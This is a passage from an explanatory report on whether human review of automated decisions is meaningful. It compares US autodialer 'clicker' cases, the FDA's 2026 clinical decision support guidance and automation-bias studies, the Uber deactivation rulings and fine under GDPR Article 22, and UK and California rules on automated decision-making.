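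A requirement of human selection can become a formality too. TCPAWorld noted growing interest in "human selection" systems, in which a person decides the order of the calls as well as clicking. The calling-software company Scale to Win offers campaigns a "manual selection" step. Scale to Win's *What is the Clicker?* explains that volunteers request a batch of up to 200 mobile numbers and press "Approve ID" for each one. In most browsers they can hold down the Enter key instead. They can also do all this weeks before anyone makes a call, whereas in *Meier* the approvals took place at the time of dialling.

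### A job that consists of clicking

The human-intervention test created demand for dialing systems that met it as cheaply as possible. According to Troutman's *Put to the Test?* (2020), HCI's successes in court brought it "a large number of new clients". Another debt collector, CBE, built its own "Manual Clicker Application", in which an employee places a call by clicking a bull's-eye, as insideARM reports in *Using ACA v. FCC Decision, District of Nevada Grants Summary Judgment*. That system also passed the test. None of these companies had a legal reason to give the person clicking more information or time, because the extra cost would not have improved its position in court.

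The clicks had a limited benefit. They cost money and slowed the callers down, which may have prevented some calls. But at one click every five seconds, two people could still start 10,000 calls in a seven-hour day, if enough colleagues were free to talk. A company with valuable transactions, such as supplier payments, would hardly notice the cost of employing two people just to approve them.

Scale to Win now lets customers turn off the clicking requirement, citing a change in the federal rules. Customers select "do not require clicking" and see a legal disclaimer, after which their next campaign can start without anyone approving the numbers. The company describes clicking as a legal compliance step and says it "can be a bit frustrating". It does not suggest that clicking ever helped campaigns avoid calling the wrong people.

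## Medical software that stays unregulated if a clinician can review its advice

The telephone cases depended on whether someone clicked, and the courts did not consider what that person knew about the call. US medical-device law requires more. Software that advises doctors can stay outside that law if the doctors can check its advice, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, has described in detail what doctors need in order to check it.

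The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. The Act removed some "clinical decision support" software from the legal definition of a medical device. The term covers many programs that help with decisions about patients, from vaccination reminders to lists of possible diagnoses. The definition matters to developers because they may need FDA clearance or approval before selling a device. The test for exemption applies to each function separately, so one product can contain both regulated and exempt functions.

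### The four criteria

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads the Act. This guidance is not binding, but it tells developers when to expect enforcement. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. A function is exempt only if its intended use meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
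2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

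The first two criteria concern data, and software that fails either one cannot qualify through human review. Software that looks for tumours in X-rays is a device no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its findings. A program that uses a single laboratory blood glucose result can qualify for the exemption, but one that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor cannot.

The other two criteria come close to requiring meaningful human involvement. The reviewer must be a licensed, registered or certified professional, and software that advises patients or carers directly does not qualify. The FDA also expects the software to leave the judgement to the professional and give them the information and time to make it. The US health secretary can withdraw the exemption from a function reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

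### What the clinician should be able to see

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining, in the software or its labelling, the software's intended use, inputs and method, how they validated it, and what is known and unknown about the particular patient. This applies even if the software is complex or proprietary. Developers may use another approach if it also enables independent review.

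*2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a full transcript of the guidance by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, includes worked examples of software that stays unregulated and software that does not. The table compares two of these examples. One program suggests treatments for kidney failure. The other uses the radiologist's written report, not the image itself, to suggest what to do after a patient's annual mammogram.

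| What the clinician needs to know | Kidney-failure program (exempt) | Mammogram follow-up program (a device) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | States the users and patients; the decision is not urgent | The same |
| Inputs | Identifies the data it takes from the medical record and the quality they need | Does not adequately disclose which data it considers |
| Method | Describes the algorithm in plain language and names the guidelines it applies | Reveals that developers trained an algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 sites |
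| Validation | Relies on guidelines that describe the clinical studies behind them | Gives summary results, but not enough detail to judge whether they apply to other patients |
| This patient | Shows how the patient matches the guidelines and whether any expected data are missing | Does not show which variables most influenced the recommendation |

The mammogram program fails only the fourth criterion because, according to the FDA, a clinician has no adequate way to check its advice. The FDA does not suggest that the advice is worse than the kidney program's.

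In another pair of examples, two programs search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is exempt because it provides the full studies, identifies those that best match the patient and shows the warnings from the drugs' labels. The depression program leaves these out, so it is a device. Its developer could presumably make it exempt by adding them, without changing its recommendations.

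The fourth criterion is harder to apply to a model whose reasoning nobody can fully trace. The FDA lists machine learning among the methods that a developer may summarise, but a general summary does not explain why the model recommended a particular drug for a particular patient. The law firm Covington criticises the guidance for not addressing how AI products, including chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria.

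Too much explanation can also prevent review. The FDA wants developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and to avoid overloading the reader. It says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to check whether they meet the criterion, but it does not specify which cases or what result would be good enough. A usability test could show that doctors can find and understand the explanation, but it would reveal less about whether they open it during a busy shift.

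### When there is no time to review

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, even if it explains its advice clearly, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for that advice. The FDA links this to automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared, and says urgency makes the bias worse. An alarm that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it uses only ordinary medical records.

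Two examples in the guidance show how urgency affects whether the FDA regulates a program. The first program estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to regulate it. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA will oversee it as a device. The clinician and the data are the same in both versions. But a doctor has time to look up the evidence for a long-term estimate and discuss it with the patient at the next appointment, and may have to act on a 24-hour prediction at once.

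Under FDA policy, software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can also go unregulated if a professional reviews the estimate, but software that predicts death during the operation from near-real-time measurements cannot. Covington points out that the agency has not said where between these extremes a decision becomes time-critical. According to the National Law Review, "time-critical" could cover many health care settings.

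The time rule follows from the purpose of the exemption, which is to rely on clinicians when they can check the advice and have the FDA examine the software when they can't. A law on AI agents could likewise disregard approvals that people must give within seconds.

When the FDA decides whether a clinician can review software's advice independently, it also considers how automated the software is. It gives no scale for this, which leaves open how much automation is too much, a question the Supreme Court declined to answer in *Duguid*. Several of the FDA's examples offer some guidance by describing the software's output as a draft for the clinician to review, revise and finalise, such as a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment. A clinician who has to finish a plan has more opportunity to notice a mistake than one who only has to accept it.

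### The change on single recommendations

The 2022 guidance had also required software to offer several options. Because the statute uses the plural "recommendations", the FDA treated software that gave one specific answer as a device. Developers therefore seemed to need a list of options even when only one made clinical sense.

As of January 2026, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The policy also covers the cardiovascular risk estimate.

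Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* calls the policy a significant departure and says software that gives a single recommendation may fall outside the definition of a device. Covington argues that the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute and has only chosen not to enforce it. The wording of the guidance supports Covington, since the FDA still maintains that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. A developer who relies on the new policy therefore depends on the FDA's decision not to enforce, which the agency could later reverse without any change in the law.

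Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the new guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. McDermott Will & Schulte expects it to let more products reach the market without prior FDA review (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026). Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that it imposed conditions not in the statute. Covington welcomes the change on single recommendations but notes that the FDA hasn't explained how a developer should establish that only one option is "clinically appropriate".

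The change makes rubber-stamping easier in one respect, because a clinician who sees only one option just has to agree with it instead of choosing among several. But the old rule was a weak safeguard. It allowed ranked lists, so a hurried clinician could always take the first item, and a list padded with poor options might even have encouraged this.

Cooley also objects to the evidence behind the FDA's concern about automation bias. The agency cites only a 2004 aerospace paper, which predates the widespread use of smartphones. Newer evidence from medicine mostly supports the concern, but it also casts doubt on whether better explanations solve the problem.

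### How clinicians respond to software alerts

The FDA's examples of exempt software include software that warns about drug interactions and allergies. The warnings appear when a doctor prescribes a drug, and the doctor can usually override them with a click. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode a median of 87% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems. Overriding alerts can become a habit that makes clinicians miss important ones, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

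*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted dismissing them unread. The researchers then removed two kinds of alert, about 13,000 alerts a month, and found no significant change in what doctors prescribed, so those alerts had apparently been interrupting doctors without influencing them.

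Doctors who often override alerts are not necessarily careless, since many alerts are wrong or irrelevant. At one hospital in the review of shared decision support, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant. Doctors may also have good reasons for overriding a useful alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common explanation was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which suggests that many had read the alert.

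Doctors may be less likely to override more selective alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of them, but the rate varied widely by department, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

Ignoring a warning is the opposite of automation bias, but both can have the same cause. Doctors can get on with their work by dismissing a warning or accepting a suggestion, without reading either one.

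### Trials with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by giving clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. In randomly selected consultations, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, which the doctors could ignore. Each doctor then submitted up to three diagnoses.

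Overall, doctors included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the AI assistant and 62.3% of those without it, in which they had no other reference material. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it agreed with it 55.8% of the time. In consultations where the software generated a wrong suggestion but didn't display it, doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. The difference of 17 percentage points is therefore a better measure of the assistant's influence than the 55.8%, but it was not statistically significant, and a larger trial would be needed to establish whether it is real. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

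*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial with a clearer result. In it, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned one group to receive error-free advice and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's advice. About 70% of each group used ChatGPT, and the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that the group given error-free advice scored 84.9%, 14 percentage points higher than the other group, and that the gap in accuracy of the leading diagnosis was 18.3 points.

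Patel attributes the gap to exposure to AI, but both groups had access to it. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice. The trial does show that trained physicians, who were free to ignore the advice, failed to filter out many of its errors. This is troubling for the exemption, which relies on professionals to filter out such errors.

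Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Software that analyses mammograms is a device even if a clinician can review its advice, because it uses images. The study also made the suggestions wrong unusually often, so its figures do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes at work.

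The fourth criterion assumes that clinicians will judge advice better if they can see its basis. The evidence for this is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, which is a good reason to make verification easier. But it also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

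Evidence from real care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison can't show how they would have responded to a serious error, because the researchers did not plant any.

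### Intended use and actual review

The statutory exemption covers software "intended for the purpose of enabling" independent review, regardless of how clinicians behave. The FDA judges this from the product's purpose, design and labelling, and does not ask developers to show how long doctors spend on a recommendation or how many errors they catch. Under the statute's wording, a program could stay exempt even if doctors accepted nearly every suggestion within two seconds.

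There are practical reasons for this. A developer needs to know a product's legal status before selling it, and a test based on doctors' behaviour could make the same program a device in one hospital and exempt in another, or change its status during a night shift as doctors grew tired. The developer also has little control over working conditions. The FDA's examples assume that the professional has "sufficient time and training", but the hospital decides how many patients each doctor sees, and the exemption does not require it to provide that time. A medical licence does not guarantee review either, since some physicians have signed insurance denials without reading the file.

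The Cures Act's decision-support rule requires that clinicians have information and an opportunity to think, but it doesn't require a record that they used either. The autodialer test was nearly the opposite, since it required only a click. An approval rule for AI agents could require a click as well as information and an opportunity to think, because software that stops for approval can also record what the reviewer saw and how long they took.

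The exemption also does little for software that acts. It covers programs that recommend a treatment, and the FDA is still considering how to regulate those that order one. On 18 August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices that proposes assessing risk by how much the software does and by the consequences of a wrong output (FDA, 2026). FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists four levels of activity: giving information without directing the user, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously.

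In the FDA's discussion paper, risk depends on the software's task as well as on human supervision. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* cites the paper's example that software prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than software starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not explained which generative AI functions are devices. The FDA acknowledges that some AI agents may fall outside device regulation, and asks whether those that qualify as devices need additional oversight.

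In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to apply the statutory exemptions before it assesses risk. It also warns that sharp boundaries between categories may lead manufacturers to design around the boundaries instead of the actual risk. The decision-support exemption has such a boundary, but to qualify for it, the developer of the depression program would have to give doctors the studies behind its advice, which would be a useful side effect.

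## Uber's driver deactivations and the European rule on solely automated decisions

US courts accepted a mere click as human intervention in the autodialer cases, but under European data protection law it matters what the person who clicked actually did. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts important decisions about people that software makes alone, and a company can't avoid the restriction by employing someone who simply goes along with the software. Much of the case law concerns Uber, the ride-hailing company, which closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Dutch judges have disagreed about whether Uber's staff had any real part in those decisions.

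### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021) reports that European regulators read this right as a general ban with a few exceptions. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) lists three: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

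Real human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, though the rest of the GDPR still applies. A decision can also fall outside it because its effects are too small. In a 2021 case against Ola, a competitor of Uber, drivers failed to prove to an Amsterdam court that the company's automated systems for assigning trips and detecting irregularities affected them significantly (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*). But Ola's software also imposed a financial penalty when it classified a ride as invalid, and the court found that effect significant because it changed what drivers were owed under their contracts.

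The rule protects individuals, so it could well cover an AI agent that turns down loan applicants or closes customers' accounts, but it would rarely cover one that pays corporate suppliers.

### Authority, competence and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR does not define "solely", but the EU's data protection regulators did in joint guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), their test requires human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, this person should also consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's output without influencing the result, the regulators still regard the decision as solely automated.

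This covers most of what makes human involvement meaningful. It doesn't mention how much time a reviewer needs, although someone with ten seconds per case could hardly consider all the relevant data.

A company can use a job description and a training record to show that a reviewer has authority and competence, but these documents don't show whether the reviewer ever disagrees with the software. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), addressed this in a draft it released for consultation in March 2025. PPC Land (2026) reports that the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted.

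A different problem arises when one company's software largely determines a decision made by another company's staff. The EU Court of Justice ruled on such a case in December 2023, in which a bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

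The judges wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could have asked only the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how the score worked. SCHUFA did know, but it would have had no duty to explain the score to the applicant.

Before the ruling, Gellert and colleagues thought Article 22 arguably did not apply when a bank employee denied a loan on an AI system's recommendation. That position is now harder to defend, at least if the recommendation comes from another company. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose software scores job applicants might be deciding who is rejected, if employers nearly always follow the scores.

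The Court did not set a threshold for "strongly". Near-total agreement between reviewer and software suggests that the reviewer is deferring, but it could also mean that the software is usually right. A company would need other evidence to show which is true, and Uber's difficulties in court were largely about such evidence.

### Two uncontested accounts in 2021

Several disputes about Uber's deactivations are easy to confuse, partly because the App Drivers & Couriers Union supported drivers in more than one of them. The table lists them separately.

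| Dispute | What Uber did | Human involvement | Result under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court, February 2021 | Deactivated accounts over alleged fraud | Uber did not appear in court to describe any | Solely automated |
| Same court, March 2021 (a separate case) | Permanently deactivated four drivers over alleged fraud | Review by a specialist team, according to Uber | Not solely automated |
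| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, April 2023 (appeal in the March case) | The same four deactivations | An interview with one driver; for the other three, review that Uber failed to show was more than symbolic | Solely automated for three drivers |
| Dutch regulator, August 2026 | Suspended drivers over suspected fraud, and suspended or removed them over low ratings | None, according to the regulator | Solely automated; Uber has appealed |

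In the February case, the court issued a default judgment because Uber did not take part. It declared the decisions solely automated, according to lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog. It also ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers, as reported in UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

In the March case, by contrast, the court accepted Uber's review process as "meaningful human intervention". Uber had accused the drivers of tricks such as posing as both driver and passenger to collect cancellation fees, or manipulating the app to spot expensive rides before accepting them. According to Uber's account, as set out by Van Helden, software detected signs of possible fraud, a specialist team investigated them using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and Uber deactivated an account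 only if two members of the team agreed.

The court accepted Uber's account in March because the drivers did not contest it. Gellert and colleagues explain that, in Dutch civil procedure, a court treats one party's statement as proven if the other party does not dispute it. Uber had not challenged the drivers' account in February, so the two results, a few weeks apart, are poor evidence of what its staff did.

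The March account seemed persuasive. Gellert and colleagues, specialists in this field, called the case clear-cut because a whole team took the decisions. An Uber spokesperson quoted by TaxiPoint said the court had confirmed that Uber's processes "have meaningful human involvement".

### What Uber failed to show on appeal

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed most of that result on 4 April 2023. It decided two linked cases the same day, one against Uber and one against Ola, which mainly concerned drivers' access to their data and to explanations of systems such as ride matching and pricing. Only the deactivation case depended on whether human review had been real.

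BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* gives the fullest account. Uber described the same two-stage process, in which software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and two employees then had to consider other facts and circumstances before they confirmed or ruled it out. This time the drivers disputed that the review was meaningful. The court held that Uber had not adequately explained how the employees influenced the decisions about drivers 1, 2 and 4. It also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. Their deactivation messages had not specified what they had done wrong.

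The review team worked in Kraków, far from the drivers in the UK and Portugal. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court as saying that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act".

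Fountain Court, BDK Advokati and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) all report that the drivers won on the question of meaningful human intervention. WageIndicator ends its summary with the opposite result, that all the cases involved such intervention. That matches the 2021 ruling, which the appeal court overturned for these three drivers.

Driver 3 lost because the court found human intervention sufficiently plausible. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The same software and review team had therefore produced a solely automated decision about one driver and a human decision about another. Article 22 depends on how each decision was made, whereas the US exemption for medical software depends on the product's intended use.

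An interview with the driver is reasonable evidence of human review, since it gives the reviewer information the software did not have. But it can become a formality if the interviewer reads out the accusation and then closes the account. Interviews also would not suit every approval step. A clerk who approves supplier payments has nobody to interview for most of them, although calling a supplier about a changed account number would serve a similar purpose.

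### Who has to prove that review was real

The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees in Kraków read the files before approving deactivations, but it did not find that they had failed to read them. The drivers' union ADCU goes further in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, where it says the court found the review "nothing more than a symbolic act".

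A party to a Dutch civil case normally has to prove the facts it relies on. Drivers who claimed that Uber broke Article 22 would therefore have to prove that no real review took place, even though only Uber had the records. Zwenneblog (2023) asks whether the appeal ruling partly reversed this burden. A narrower explanation is that the court expected Uber to support its defence with details that only Uber could supply. That expectation would be consistent with the GDPR, which makes companies responsible for showing that they comply with its basic principles.

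A company in Uber's position needs evidence of how staff reviewed particular decisions. A written protocol and a rule that two people must agree were not enough, since both people can accept what the software suggests. Figures on how often the team cleared drivers the software had flagged would have been more useful, as would a note in each file on what the reviewer had checked. The same company might have won with better records and the same staff, so such rulings are limited evidence of the quality of review.

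The appeal court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions applies only if the decisions are solely automated. Because Uber had failed to show real human review, it also had to explain its software to the drivers, including the factors the software used and their relative weight at an aggregate level. The court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything.

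Metikoš criticises this narrow reading of the right because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human makes. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority ordered an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a real reviewer is exempt from the ban and does not have to explain its software under this provision. The person affected may therefore learn less about a decision that a human reviewed than about a fully automated one.

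Uber did not give the drivers what the court had ordered. ADCU reports that Uber instead supplied more information about the human review, which the appeal court had dismissed as symbolic, and argued again that the decisions had not been automated. On 5 October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber had incurred €584,000 in penalties in the case of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day. The judge refused to cap the penalties and wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

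### The fine for decisions without any human

The 2023 ruling was about a token human. The largest penalty against Uber concerns decisions in which the regulator found no human at all.

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The French regulator passed the case to the Dutch data protection authority (AP) because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The AP fined Uber €824.99 million in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and publicly confirmed the fine on 21 August, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Sterling describes it as the second-largest GDPR fine so far.

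The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, such as an apparent detour to raise the fare, and for low customer ratings. They permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch DPA also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

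Uber denies part of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. The two sides may be describing different stages of the fraud cases. The regulator objected to the automatic suspension, while Uber defended the later decision to make it permanent, which the appeal court considered in 2023. The two sides directly contradict each other about drivers with low ratings. The regulator says computers sometimes removed them permanently, and Uber says it has never automated permanent deactivation.

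The suspensions raise a problem of timing that would also arise with AI agents. A company can let software act at once and have a person check the result later. When fraud is suspected, this can be justified because waiting for a reviewer gives a dishonest driver time to continue. But the suspended driver loses income in the meantime, even if innocent. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in a statement quoted by PPC Land that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. On this view, even a temporary suspension can be a consequential action, and a later review does not make up for a missing approval step.

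Uber also calls the fine disproportionate and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, a figure that leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. PPC Land reports that the AP has not published the total number of affected drivers or said how much of the fine relates to automated decisions and how much to poor information. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, and the legal maximum was 4%.

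Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board, but has appealed against the fine. The board said on 8 October 2026 that the courts had not yet made a final decision. They may reduce or overturn the fine, since companies have overturned or are challenging nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026, according to an analysis cited by PPC Land. Even if the courts uphold the fine in full, the case will provide little guidance on how good a review must be, because the AP concluded that there was no reviewer and so did not need to assess a reviewer's authority, competence or effort.

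PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it is preparing a class action. A separate collective action by the foundation WIE International goes beyond deactivations. The foundation alleges in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its summons, that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement. It represents people who have driven for Uber since December 2020 in seven countries, including the UK. Its economists preliminarily estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year.

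These are one side's allegations, but the case could test how far an approval rule can extend. Uber could plausibly have a person review each permanent deactivation, but having someone approve every fare and every match between driver and passenger would completely change the service. If a court found these decisions significant and solely automated, Uber would have to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22 or change how it makes them. WIE International argues that no exception applies.

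### The UK's statutory test

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament put into the statute roughly what the EU's regulators had said in guidelines, so a company can no longer argue from the literal wording of the law that having a token reviewer means a decision was not "solely" automated.

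The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work. Ministers can also make regulations stating that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. Such regulations could give companies more certainty than waiting for a court ruling would, but a badly drafted one could let a weak form of review qualify.

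The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026. In earlier guidance on AI, the ICO had warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Under that earlier guidance, the company bears the risk if records are missing, much as it did under the Amsterdam appeal court's ruling.

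Recruitment shows why the words "in the taking of the decision" matter. Suppose software ranks 500 job applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications before choosing whom to interview. The recruiter is meaningfully involved in the decisions about those 20 people, but the other 480 have also received a decision, without anyone looking at their applications. An approval step that covers only the software's positive recommendations would miss most of the decisions.

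The UK has tightened the wording of the test but reduced its legal consequences. Companies may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Under these provisions, a platform could therefore suspend a driver automatically and offer human review afterwards, the sequence that Verdier objected to in the Dutch case. It would also have less reason to claim falsely that a person had reviewed the suspension first, because the lack of a reviewer would no longer generally make the decision unlawful.

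The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would loosen the EU rule by turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that a company could decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. Companies would then find it easier to defend full automation openly, but those that claimed to have human review would still need evidence that it was real.

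## Human review in the California, Colorado and EU laws on AI

The GDPR predates today's AI products. Newer rules written with those products in mind differ on whether adding a human reviewer takes a system outside the law. California's rules exempt a system if its reviewer meets certain conditions. Colorado's law usually still applies, because it covers software that influences a decision even when a person makes it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems and regulates them just as much once they have it.

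Hiring is a good test case because all three laws cover it. In the earlier example, an employer's software scores and ranks 500 job applicants. A hiring manager confirms the top 20 for interview, either after studying their applications or after glancing at their names, and the employer rejects the other 480.

### California's exemption for human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT), made under the state's consumer privacy law, apply from 1 January 2027. They cover software that uses personal information to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that software does this when a business uses its output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". Significant decisions are those that provide or deny people financial services, housing, education,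 work or health care.

A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they meet three conditions:

1. They know how to interpret and use the output.
2. They review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

An employer whose software counts as ADMT must assess the software's risks, notify applicants before using it and tell those who ask how the employer used its output. The employer must usually let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception to this last requirement for software used in hiring solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Software could therefore reject an applicant without anyone reading the application, and the applicant might have no right to a human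 appeal.

An earlier draft of the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decisions, which could have included software that merely helped a manager choose. The agency narrowed the scope by changing "facilitate" to "replace" and adding "without human involvement". *FSOR Appendix B*, part of the agency's final statement of reasons, summarises comments on the revised draft and the agency's replies.

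Several commenters welcomed the change because it focused the rules on systems that operate without human oversight. Others wanted the agency to go further and regulate only fully automated systems, but the agency answered that the privacy statute was not limited to "solely" automated decisions. Some also objected to the second condition, arguing that nobody could review all "relevant" information and that a reviewer should need only the knowledge to analyse outputs "when appropriate", without checking each result. The agency replied that a reviewer need not analyse "all" information, but it kept the condition, so a manager who is merely available to check the software's results does not meet it.

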